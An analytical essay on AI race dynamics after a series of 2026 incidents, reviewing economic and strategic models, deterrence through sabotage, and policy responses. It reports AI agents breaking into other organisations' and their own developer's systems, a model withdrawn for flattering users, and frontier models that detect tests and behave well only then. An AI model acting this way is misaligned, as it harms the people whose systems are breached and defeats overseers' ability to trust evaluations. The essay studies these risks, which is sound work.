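These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then set κ so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The first row therefore mostly reflects Gan's assumptions, and the others follow from the equations. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. That is still a large reduction, but it is 21 percentage points rather than 69.

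The common rule is also close to a ban. The companies finish in 69 months on 0.06 per cent of their computing power only because that power has by then grown about 2,900-fold. It isn't obvious who would keep paying for that growth while the products barely improved.

Gan's result on the number of companies is less secure than the others. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional ones make everyone slightly less reckless. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can last. If this model is closer to the truth than Gan's, merging three companies into two would do little good, but replacing the most reckless one might help a lot.

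### One company's restraint, open publication and audits

If one of Gan's three companies slows to the common rule's pace on its own, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, in which competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. Restraint can spread in both models, but in Gan's baseline it doesn't spread far.

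Open publication does much better in theory. If every company immediately published its findings on stronger AI, none could get ahead, because each company's research would speed up all of them equally. Gan shows that the companies would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But they would have to publish everything without delay. Any delay gives the publisher a head start, and companies could keep their best work private. Foreign rivals and attackers could also read the findings, which makes support for this remedy especially hard to win after an attack.

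Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies would also raise the share for research from 50 to 75 per cent, all the computing power they had left. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

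Or suppose audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive. At an unchanged pace the risk would fall to 63 per cent, but the companies would speed up and the risk would end up at 66 per cent. Risk compensation again reduces the gain, but here only by about a quarter. A fall from 75 to 54 or 66 per cent would still be well worth having. The model also doesn't cover whether auditors would catch a dangerous system before its release, which is much of what audits are for.

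### Could competitors slow down without a rule?

In Gan's model, companies pick one research share and stick to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster can happen whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means keeping level with safety.

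The outcome depends on the hazard and on two thresholds. The lower is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how fast that profit shrinks with its rival's progress. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing, because each would gain by racing no matter what the other did. Above 1, they can't sustain permanent racing, because even a firm whose rival always races would rather pause for a while. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible, because each firm prefers pacing but will race if it expects the other to. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds and makes restraint easier.

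Even so, firms don't always slow down when the hazard is high. If safety is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm that can work on a model for some time before its rival sees it can build a lead in secret. In the middle range, pacing can be sustained only if this delay is short enough. With the same example values and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. When the hazard is above 1, secrecy no longer prevents pacing.

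Tan (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states that are about to deploy an AI that can do all human intellectual work. In this model, a disaster would hurt both states equally, whichever of them caused it. So when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival do so, the harm from a disaster is the same in both cases and cancels out.

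For example, suppose deployment costs 30 and has a 60 per cent chance of going safely, a disaster costs each state 500, and the winner takes everything. Each state deploys if the AI is worth more than 50 (30/0.6), even though its break-even value is 383 once the disaster is counted. Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the break-even value to 717, but states still deploy at anything above 50. Tan concludes that warning shots won't slow the race.

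Tan's algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will still deploy, and just as dangerously. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can wait together. That seems to better describe companies that spend months on each new system and watch one another's releases. Tan's model fits a secret final sprint, in which each side thinks the other is days from finishing.

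Competition can also make firms hesitate. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay its own AI to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting would be a sensible reaction to an accident at another company, provided arriving second isn't too great a disadvantage.

### An agreement that runs out of time

A rule that binds all domestic competitors doesn't bind foreign ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models a leading country and a follower six months behind that are considering a joint pause. In the model, the follower gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gradually loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

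Computing power keeps growing during the pause, though, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months. As the leader's time to react shrinks, it needs more inspection, and eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify would delay this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of inspection would delay it to 31.8. If inspection cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile.

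The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. But the dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains, so the main lesson is that inspectors need to get better during a pause. Katzke and Futerman are less concerned about inspection. They argue that each side needs only modest confidence in the other, because a race to superintelligence would be so much worse for both than restraint.

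Gan also warns in the companion paper that if the leading country acts alone while the follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the danger to the world, because the two countries end up side by side at the most dangerous stage.

### What an attack changes

An attack changes what competitors believe, and in the models this can matter as much as a change in the technology. The table covers one belief at a time. The first two rows use Gan's three companies, the next two use Armstrong and colleagues' two teams, and the last uses the example for Tan's model.

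| New belief after the attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is 1.8 times as hazardous | Companies spend 50% of computing power on stronger AI | About 8% |
| The prize is 75% of the industry's value, not 50% | 50% | 95%, the most possible |
| Enmity is 0.5, not 0.2 (lead of 0.2) | No chance of disaster | 60% |
| The lead is 0.2, not 0.5 (enmity of 0.5) | No chance of disaster | 60% |
| The rival's AI is 55% likely to be safe, not 60% | A state deploys if AI is worth more than 50 | More than 8 |

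Only the first change slows the companies down. Gan doesn't calculate that row, but it follows from the equations. If every source of hazard looks 1.8 times as large, the benefit of a month's delay does too, and the companies stop where that benefit reaches 8.3 per cent. If they were wrong and AI was no more hazardous than before, the mistake would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

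An attack can easily make the prize seem larger too, since a system that can shut down a country's hospitals looks valuable as well as dangerous. If the companies come to think that AI is 1.8 times as hazardous and that the prize depends twice as strongly on arriving early, the second change slightly outweighs the first and the race gets a little faster. This may be why people who agree about how frightening an attack was can still disagree about what it will lead to.

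The kind of hazard matters too. A runaway agent is evidence that AI might escape its developers' control, which is the danger in Gan's model. A successful attack by a foreign intelligence service whose AI agents followed instructions is mainly evidence about the rival and the value of winning the race. It raises enmity and makes the rival seem closer in capability. It may also suggest that AI is easier to control than people feared.

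Flaws in the attack can make the race either safer or more dangerous. If the agents' mistakes show that the rival is further behind than previously thought, the leader can take more care over safety. But an attack shows only the minimum that the attacker can do, and officials may assume that it kept something better in reserve. Tan's model is especially grim if they blame the mistakes on the rival's carelessness, because a state that thinks its own AI is safer has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster it fears. In the last row of the table, doubling the harm from a disaster would make the state deploy a worthless AI to stop the rival from going first.

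An attack can raise or lower the amount of trust a state needs before it holds back. In the earlier example of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state held back if it was more than two-thirds sure its rival would do the same. If an attack makes racing look more dangerous, so that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 8 and both racing is worth 1 instead of 4, the state needs to be only 17 per cent sure. If the attack instead makes winning look better, so that racing alone is worth 9.5 instead of 8, the state needs to be 89 per cent sure.

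The attack may also reduce the state's trust in its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm that worries its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster, even though each would rather stop if the other did. Slow detection has a similar effect, because a firm that stops earns no trust until its rival notices. Governments that respond to an attack with secrecy make both the distrust and the slow detection worse.

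All of this assumes that competitors calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Its results suggest that players took more risks after they fell behind or saw an opponent take risks, and that their appetite for risk did not fully explain this. A foreign attack would seem to show a government both that it had fallen behind and that a rival was taking risks, although governments make decisions under very different conditions from players in a game. Players who chose the unsafe option in the first round also tended to keep choosing it. If governments behave similarly, the decisions they make in the first weeks after an attack, when they know least about it, could determine the pace of the race for years.

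## How an AI race could make the aftermath more dangerous, and the case that it would not

A government that starts racing after an attack may do more harm than the attack did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China carries three risks: the country that starts it may lose, the race may provoke a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Dangerous capabilities could also spread to smaller powers and armed groups. Other scholars think that some of these dangers are exaggerated, or that holding back would be worse.

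### War by mistake

News of the Medicare breach broke while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was on a state visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that the breach raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI taking hostile action without a political decision behind it. The Hugging Face attack had arguably raised that prospect two months earlier, but the Medicare breach affected a government. If the breached portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Chinese officials would have had to decide, during Xi's visit, whether an American company's agent had acted on orders. A race would put more agents into rivals' networks and make officials less willing to believe that a breach was accidental.

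Automated defences could make such a mistake much worse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading sent American share prices down and most of the way back up within an hour. For example, one country's software might detect an intruder and disable the server it came from, which also carries part of another country's military communications. The second country's software treats this as an attack and retaliates. Within minutes, commanders on both sides lose contact with some of their forces, and each side's records show the other striking first. A missile strike can't be reversed the way exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the flash crash. Brundage adds that hotlines may be too slow for such a war, and that there is no public sign of much preparation for it.

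Some governments might deliberately remove people from the decision to retaliate. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate by itself if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. A few broken undersea cables could look a lot like an attack on the country's internet connection. Rendall and colleagues think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, although several countries have promised to keep people in charge.

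Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. Leaders go to war when they think it better than their other options. Past cyberattacks support him. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, and the United States and its allies responded with sanctions and criminal charges. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also locates the danger in human decisions rather than in AI.

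Leaders can still choose war because of a false report. An intrusion by a runaway agent would be most dangerous during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, when officials already expect an attack. In calmer times it would probably lead to a diplomatic protest.

Experts also disagree about how hidden intrusions affect military commanders. James Fearon thinks that commanders who suspect an enemy is inside their systems will hesitate to start any complicated operation, so cyber weapons could make peace slightly more likely. Rendall and colleagues worry that commanders who don't suspect an intrusion may enter a confrontation thinking they can win. A well-publicised attack would make suspicion more common, which slightly supports Fearon's view.

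### Preventive attack and the threat of sabotage

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. Mueller considers this the most relevant path from an AI race to war. The attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

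In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a country whether or not the rival controlled it. Each country therefore threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to building one, and holds back because it expects the other to carry out the threat.

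They think the great powers are already in this position, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is not. Burying a huge data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers or bribed employees could still get in.

The saboteur would start with mild measures and escalate if they failed. The steps and examples below come from Hendrycks and colleagues. The last column is a judgement based on the incidents of 2026.

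| Step | Examples | Could runaway agents or an ordinary fault look the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their devices | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | Yes |
| Open sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or power plants | Possibly |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants | Hardly |
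| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Hardly |

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other clearly what each step means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. AI inspectors might one day protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied. They also recommend that states develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by hacking, so that nobody has to use missiles.

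Critics have focused on whether rivals could see enough of each other's progress for the plan to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation would be harder than the plan's supporters acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Deterrence fails if a state notices a rival's progress too late, but acting too early risks attacking an ordinary product.

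Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some appeal in deterrence because it slows both sides down. But if AI makes large projects very hard to hack, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues, citing Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

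In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the plan by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the impulse, but milder forms of sabotage are very hard to tell apart from accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But it also means that when a training run fails, the laboratory may blame a foreign state that did nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into OpenAI's own research computers. If they had got into a Chinese laboratory's computers instead, its staff could easily have taken the intrusion for covert sabotage.

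Retaliating in kind may not deter a saboteur either. Mueller points out that a state that is losing the race might gladly trade attacks on AI laboratories, because its own losses would matter less than the leader's. The leader would then have to threaten something other than the rival's AI, which would widen the dispute.

Open preventive war seems unlikely for now. Rendall and colleagues think that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not end the rival's programme. Mueller adds that China could be content to let the Americans build superintelligence first and then copy them, in which case it would gain nothing by wrecking their work. Covert sabotage is much more likely, because it is cheap and deniable. The danger of something worse would rise if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

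### Loss of control

Models of a race explain why competitors would cut back on safety, and there is some direct evidence that they do. Brundage reported in 2025 that AI companies typically allowed a few days to a few weeks for outside tests of a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

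A frightened government might take bigger risks than a company. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They think officials in an AI race could tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times as high, to avoid falling behind. This is a guess about how officials would behave, though the Cold War phrase "better dead than Red" shows that some people have thought this way before.

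Secrecy would make the faults harder to find. Outsiders helped expose both the Hugging Face attack and the hijacking of the German wiki, and far fewer outsiders would be watching a secret government project.

But competition also rewards control. An army has little use for a weapon that picks its own targets, and customers will avoid an agent that hacks government websites. Anthropic's newer models did severe harm in far fewer of the company's simulated exercises than Mythos 5 had. Kempkey and colleagues accept that the pressure to use unsafe AI in wartime would be weaker if commanders preferred reliable systems to fast ones. Rivals also have a reason to share safety methods, since neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

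These incentives work best on faults that users notice. They do much less to fix an AI that behaves well only when it detects a test, and Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect tests. A race could therefore produce AI that seems more reliable every year but still fails badly when its owner most depends on it.

### Spread to smaller powers and armed groups

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues study other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and those involving armed groups, and ask whether they should be treated as a minor source of catastrophic risk. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support that assumption when it comes to the risk of great-power war or terrorism, and that the risk of loss of control needs more study.

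Small wars can draw in large powers. Researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. According to Kempkey and colleagues, India and Pakistan now have rival great powers behind them for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan. No Cold War proxy conflict led to a great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues credit this to careful and sometimes barely successful crisis management by leaders who had hours to decide, but AI may leave leaders less time in a future crisis.

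They calculate the risk by multiplying how often such conflicts occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm things down fail. With invented figures of 60 conflicts a year, 10 per cent, 20 per cent and 1 per cent, the yearly risk is about 1.2 per cent. If AI makes crises move so fast that diplomats calm them 98 per cent of the time instead of 99, the risk doubles.

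People in conflict zones also learn skills that they couldn't get from a chatbot, such as how to fly a drone past real defences. People linked to Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training, though cartel drone attacks were already rising by then. So far, human skill has spread this way, but AI has not. In countries worn down by war, officials might also hand intelligence and government work to AI because they have nobody else to do it. A faulty system would then have a lot of power in a place where few people could correct it.

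Kempkey and colleagues caution that their probabilities concern only whether a risk would rise, not by how much, and that their whole argument depends on smaller powers and groups getting hold of capable AI. A race might help them get it. Brundage cites researchers at the think tank RAND who found that AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out hackers working for powerful states. Great powers might also supply AI weapons to their allies, as they have supplied other weapons.

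But capabilities would also spread without a race, and a government that thought it was in a race might guard its best models more closely. Wider access also has benefits. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model that anyone can download to analyse the attack on it. A race probably spreads AI weapons and battlefield skills more than it spreads the best models.

### Does the argument for racing defeat itself?

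Katzke and Futerman assume, as someone who wants to race would, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then ask how the United States could build it without provoking China to attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but China could see the data centres and would have spies. China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

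The project would face two more obstacles even if nobody attacked it. First, losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic, and to get that far ahead, the AI would probably have had to improve faster than its developers could learn to control it. Second, if they did control it, a handful of people would have the power to overthrow their own government, so the United States could lose the democracy it was trying to protect even if it won the race.

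The argument works well against people who think the winner takes everything, but much less well against a government that only wants better cyber defences or a modest lead in drones. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. After an attack, most governments would probably start by seeking only that kind of advantage. But the same companies, chips and models serve both goals, so a rival might not be able to tell which one a government is pursuing.

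Their hope for cooperation depends on racing being very dangerous. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, because a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one. It would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint before it held back. If the risks of war and a coup at home raised the total risk of racing to 40 per cent, it would need to be only a little more than 60 per cent sure. Imperfect inspection would therefore be enough only if leaders took all these dangers seriously.

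Rendall and colleagues rely most on a different claim, that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence and that American behaviour could push it to start. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that most talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

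This evidence is mostly about what governments do in public. The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme just as it was signing a treaty against such weapons, and outsiders took years to find out. A superintelligence project would be harder to hide because it would need enormous data centres, though their purpose might not be obvious. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Their stronger argument is that China could race harder than it does now, and that American talk of winning gives it a reason to.

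### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from not knowing what a rival's AI can do. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union kept misjudging each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that countries will spend less time guessing if they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and more openly. She defines AGI as AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. It could then simulate a crisis before anybody acted, for instance by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misunderstand each other.

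Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see one another's test results and computing power, and she concedes that the more open country could put itself at a disadvantage. But after an attack, governments are likely to hide what they have. The missile gap also suggests that information matters more than speed, because satellite photographs corrected the American estimate of Soviet missiles, and building missiles faster could not have done that.

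Kreps's timing may also need revising. In 2025 she expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. The uncertain period could therefore be short even if nobody tries to shorten it. Kreps is still right that slow, secret development could be very dangerous, so people who want a slower pace also need a way for rivals to see that development is slow.

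### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon doubts that there would be a decisive advantage because nuclear retaliation would be so hard to escape. A successful first strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the target has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

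Fearon thinks a perfect shield would be even harder to build, because the other side could use decoys, change a missile's course at random or smuggle a bomb in with a shipment of drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon concludes that a country could survive reaching AGI second and that panic is unnecessary.

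This is the best argument against a decisive advantage, but several dangers remain. Leaders may not believe it, and, as Mueller says, their beliefs matter more than the facts when they decide whether to strike. It gives no reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons. The countermeasures could themselves cause accidents, particularly bombs hidden near foreign ports or missiles that nobody can recall after launch. Fearon also says that he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself, and he thinks the bigger danger is that individuals and small groups will get weapons of mass destruction.

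### Buying time with a lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race because AI is hard to control. He wrote that a large lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment, use some of the lead to work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The models of a race support his claim about slowing down, since a team that is far ahead can be more cautious without losing the race.

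Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished or refuse the American rules afterwards, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead to improve safety. Companies sometimes do use a lead this way: when Anthropic was ahead, it kept Mythos from general release, though it went on building stronger versions.

Racing can also shrink the lead it is meant to create. If the leader is 12 months ahead and both countries then double their speed, the follower needs only six months to reach the point where the leader is now. The leader can then do less safety work before the follower gets there, unless safety research speeds up too. Theft could shorten the lead further. A country that already has a lead therefore has good reason to slow down and use it, but the hope of gaining one does not justify starting a race.

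### The risk of standing still

The simplest argument for going faster is that there will be another attack, and a country that stops improving its AI may have to face it with outdated defences. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue against a voluntary pause. They say armed forces want exactly the dangerous capabilities that a pause would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

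This is a strong objection to one country stopping on its own. It is weaker against a common rule, if governments can check compliance, because the rival then stops too. But criminals and terrorists wouldn't follow such a rule. If the models they can get are six months behind the best ones, and the best ones stop improving for six months, attackers could catch up with defenders.

A government can reduce this problem by limiting the largest new training projects while it continues to use the models it already has to find and fix flaws. Many of the break-ins of 2025 and 2026 used weak passwords and known methods, and hospitals can install updates without superintelligence. The longer a pause lasts, however, the more it matters whether defenders have used the time to make these basic fixes.

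### The facts in dispute

People who think a lead in AI would be decisive have the most reason both to race and to fear a race. If Fearon is right that it would not be decisive, there is less to gain from winning and less danger of preventive war. There is no direct evidence either way. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and still could not get Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan, so even a very large lead can be hard to use. Superintelligence might be different, but that has not been established.

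Those who are less worried about a race mostly don't discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI could seize weapons and start wars by itself, which he considers unlikely in the near term and avoidable. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large risk to human survival or that it posed none. The incidents of 2026 show that companies can't yet reliably make their agents respect limits, but not that a stronger system would be impossible to switch off. If control turns out to be very hard, winning the race would be no protection, because the winner would be the first to lose control.

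Whether rivals are racing should be the easiest question to investigate, because data centres, chip purchases and spending leave traces. The answer also affects what restraint would achieve. If China is mainly following the United States, as Mueller thinks possible, an American slowdown would slow both countries for a while. If China already has a crash programme, an American slowdown would mostly give it time to catch up. A government that has just suffered an attack will be tempted to assume that China has such a programme, and acting on that assumption may lead China to start one.

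## What governments and companies did after the 2026 incidents

The second half of 2026 was the first real test of whether flawed AI attacks start an arms race. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and over the next two months the public learned of several more break-ins by AI agents. The test was limited because none of the attackers was a rival state, few people suffered harm, and several of the policies that followed were already under way in the spring.

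### Signs of a faster race

If the incidents had made competitors hurry, one would expect companies to have spent more, added computing capacity faster and released models more often. One would also expect governments to have expanded military AI, tightened export controls and talked more about winning.

| Sign | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | OpenAI valued at nearly $800 billion (May) | OpenAI seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion (September) |
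| Computing capacity | Growing fast | Growing fast, with more local opposition |
| New models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Mythos 5.2 (both November) |
| Military programmes | $46 billion request for the AI Arsenal | Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command |
| Export controls | China may buy H200 chips under licence | The same, plus limits on renting chips abroad |
| Official language | US officials explore an emergency channel | "Not going to be putting on brakes", then "joint guardrails" |

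Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, mentioned the first valuation to the Los Angeles Times in May. The second comes from *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion from private investors. Both valuations are rough, but investors clearly did not value OpenAI less for having attacked another company. They may have been looking only at its sales.

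The figures on computing don't separate the period before the Hugging Face attack from the period after it. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $115.8 billion. Most of that year came before the attack, and companies order chips months ahead.

Model releases are no better as a measure, since a company can give a new version number to a large or small improvement. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) finds that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. But that length was already rising quickly long before July.

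There is no good evidence that the incidents sped up or slowed AI development. The most visible change was in policy, which moved in both directions.

### The alarm over Mythos

American and Chinese officials were discussing an emergency channel for AI two months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, Mythos, the hacking model that Anthropic had withheld from general release, had alarmed both governments enough to explore reviving the idea.

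The United States and China had already held their first high-level talks on AI dangers in California in 2023. The United States sent a large delegation to follow-up talks in Geneva in 2024, but Chinese officials there treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration then let the talks drop.

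In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. By late July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Mythos probably did more to restart these talks than any of the later break-ins, although it had attacked nobody.

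Washington did not slow down despite the alarm. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks on governing AI, because they believed the winner would take everything. According to the former US official Daniel Remler, Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some said they might never catch up. But a laboratory that can't get enough chips can still copy other models, and in April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of copying American ones on an industrial scale, without saying that Beijing approved.

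### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. They did not ask for everyone to slow down at once.

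Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The heads of rival companies rarely ask in public for a limit on their own business, but Gan's model would predict this, since none of them would lose their place in the race under a common rule.

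In the same appeal, Amodei also wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, so that they could slow down. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, was blunter that month, telling a forum that nobody can do safety from second place. A Chinese official could reasonably interpret these statements as a request that China stay behind.

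In November, Amodei published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such models arrived every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half, assuming no useful work was done during it. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who had wanted fewer restrictions after the Hugging Face attack, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

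Anthropic also acted on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model do what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continues. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long, and the obvious reason for the difference is that Anthropic can't wait three months unless its rivals do too.

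Anthropic's six-week delay will probably achieve very little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. The estimate could easily be off by a good deal, but a small effect makes sense because Anthropic's researchers can use the time for smaller experiments, and nobody at OpenAI or Google has stopped work. The better case for the delay is that it shows other companies and legislators that a leading company can stop for a while and survive.

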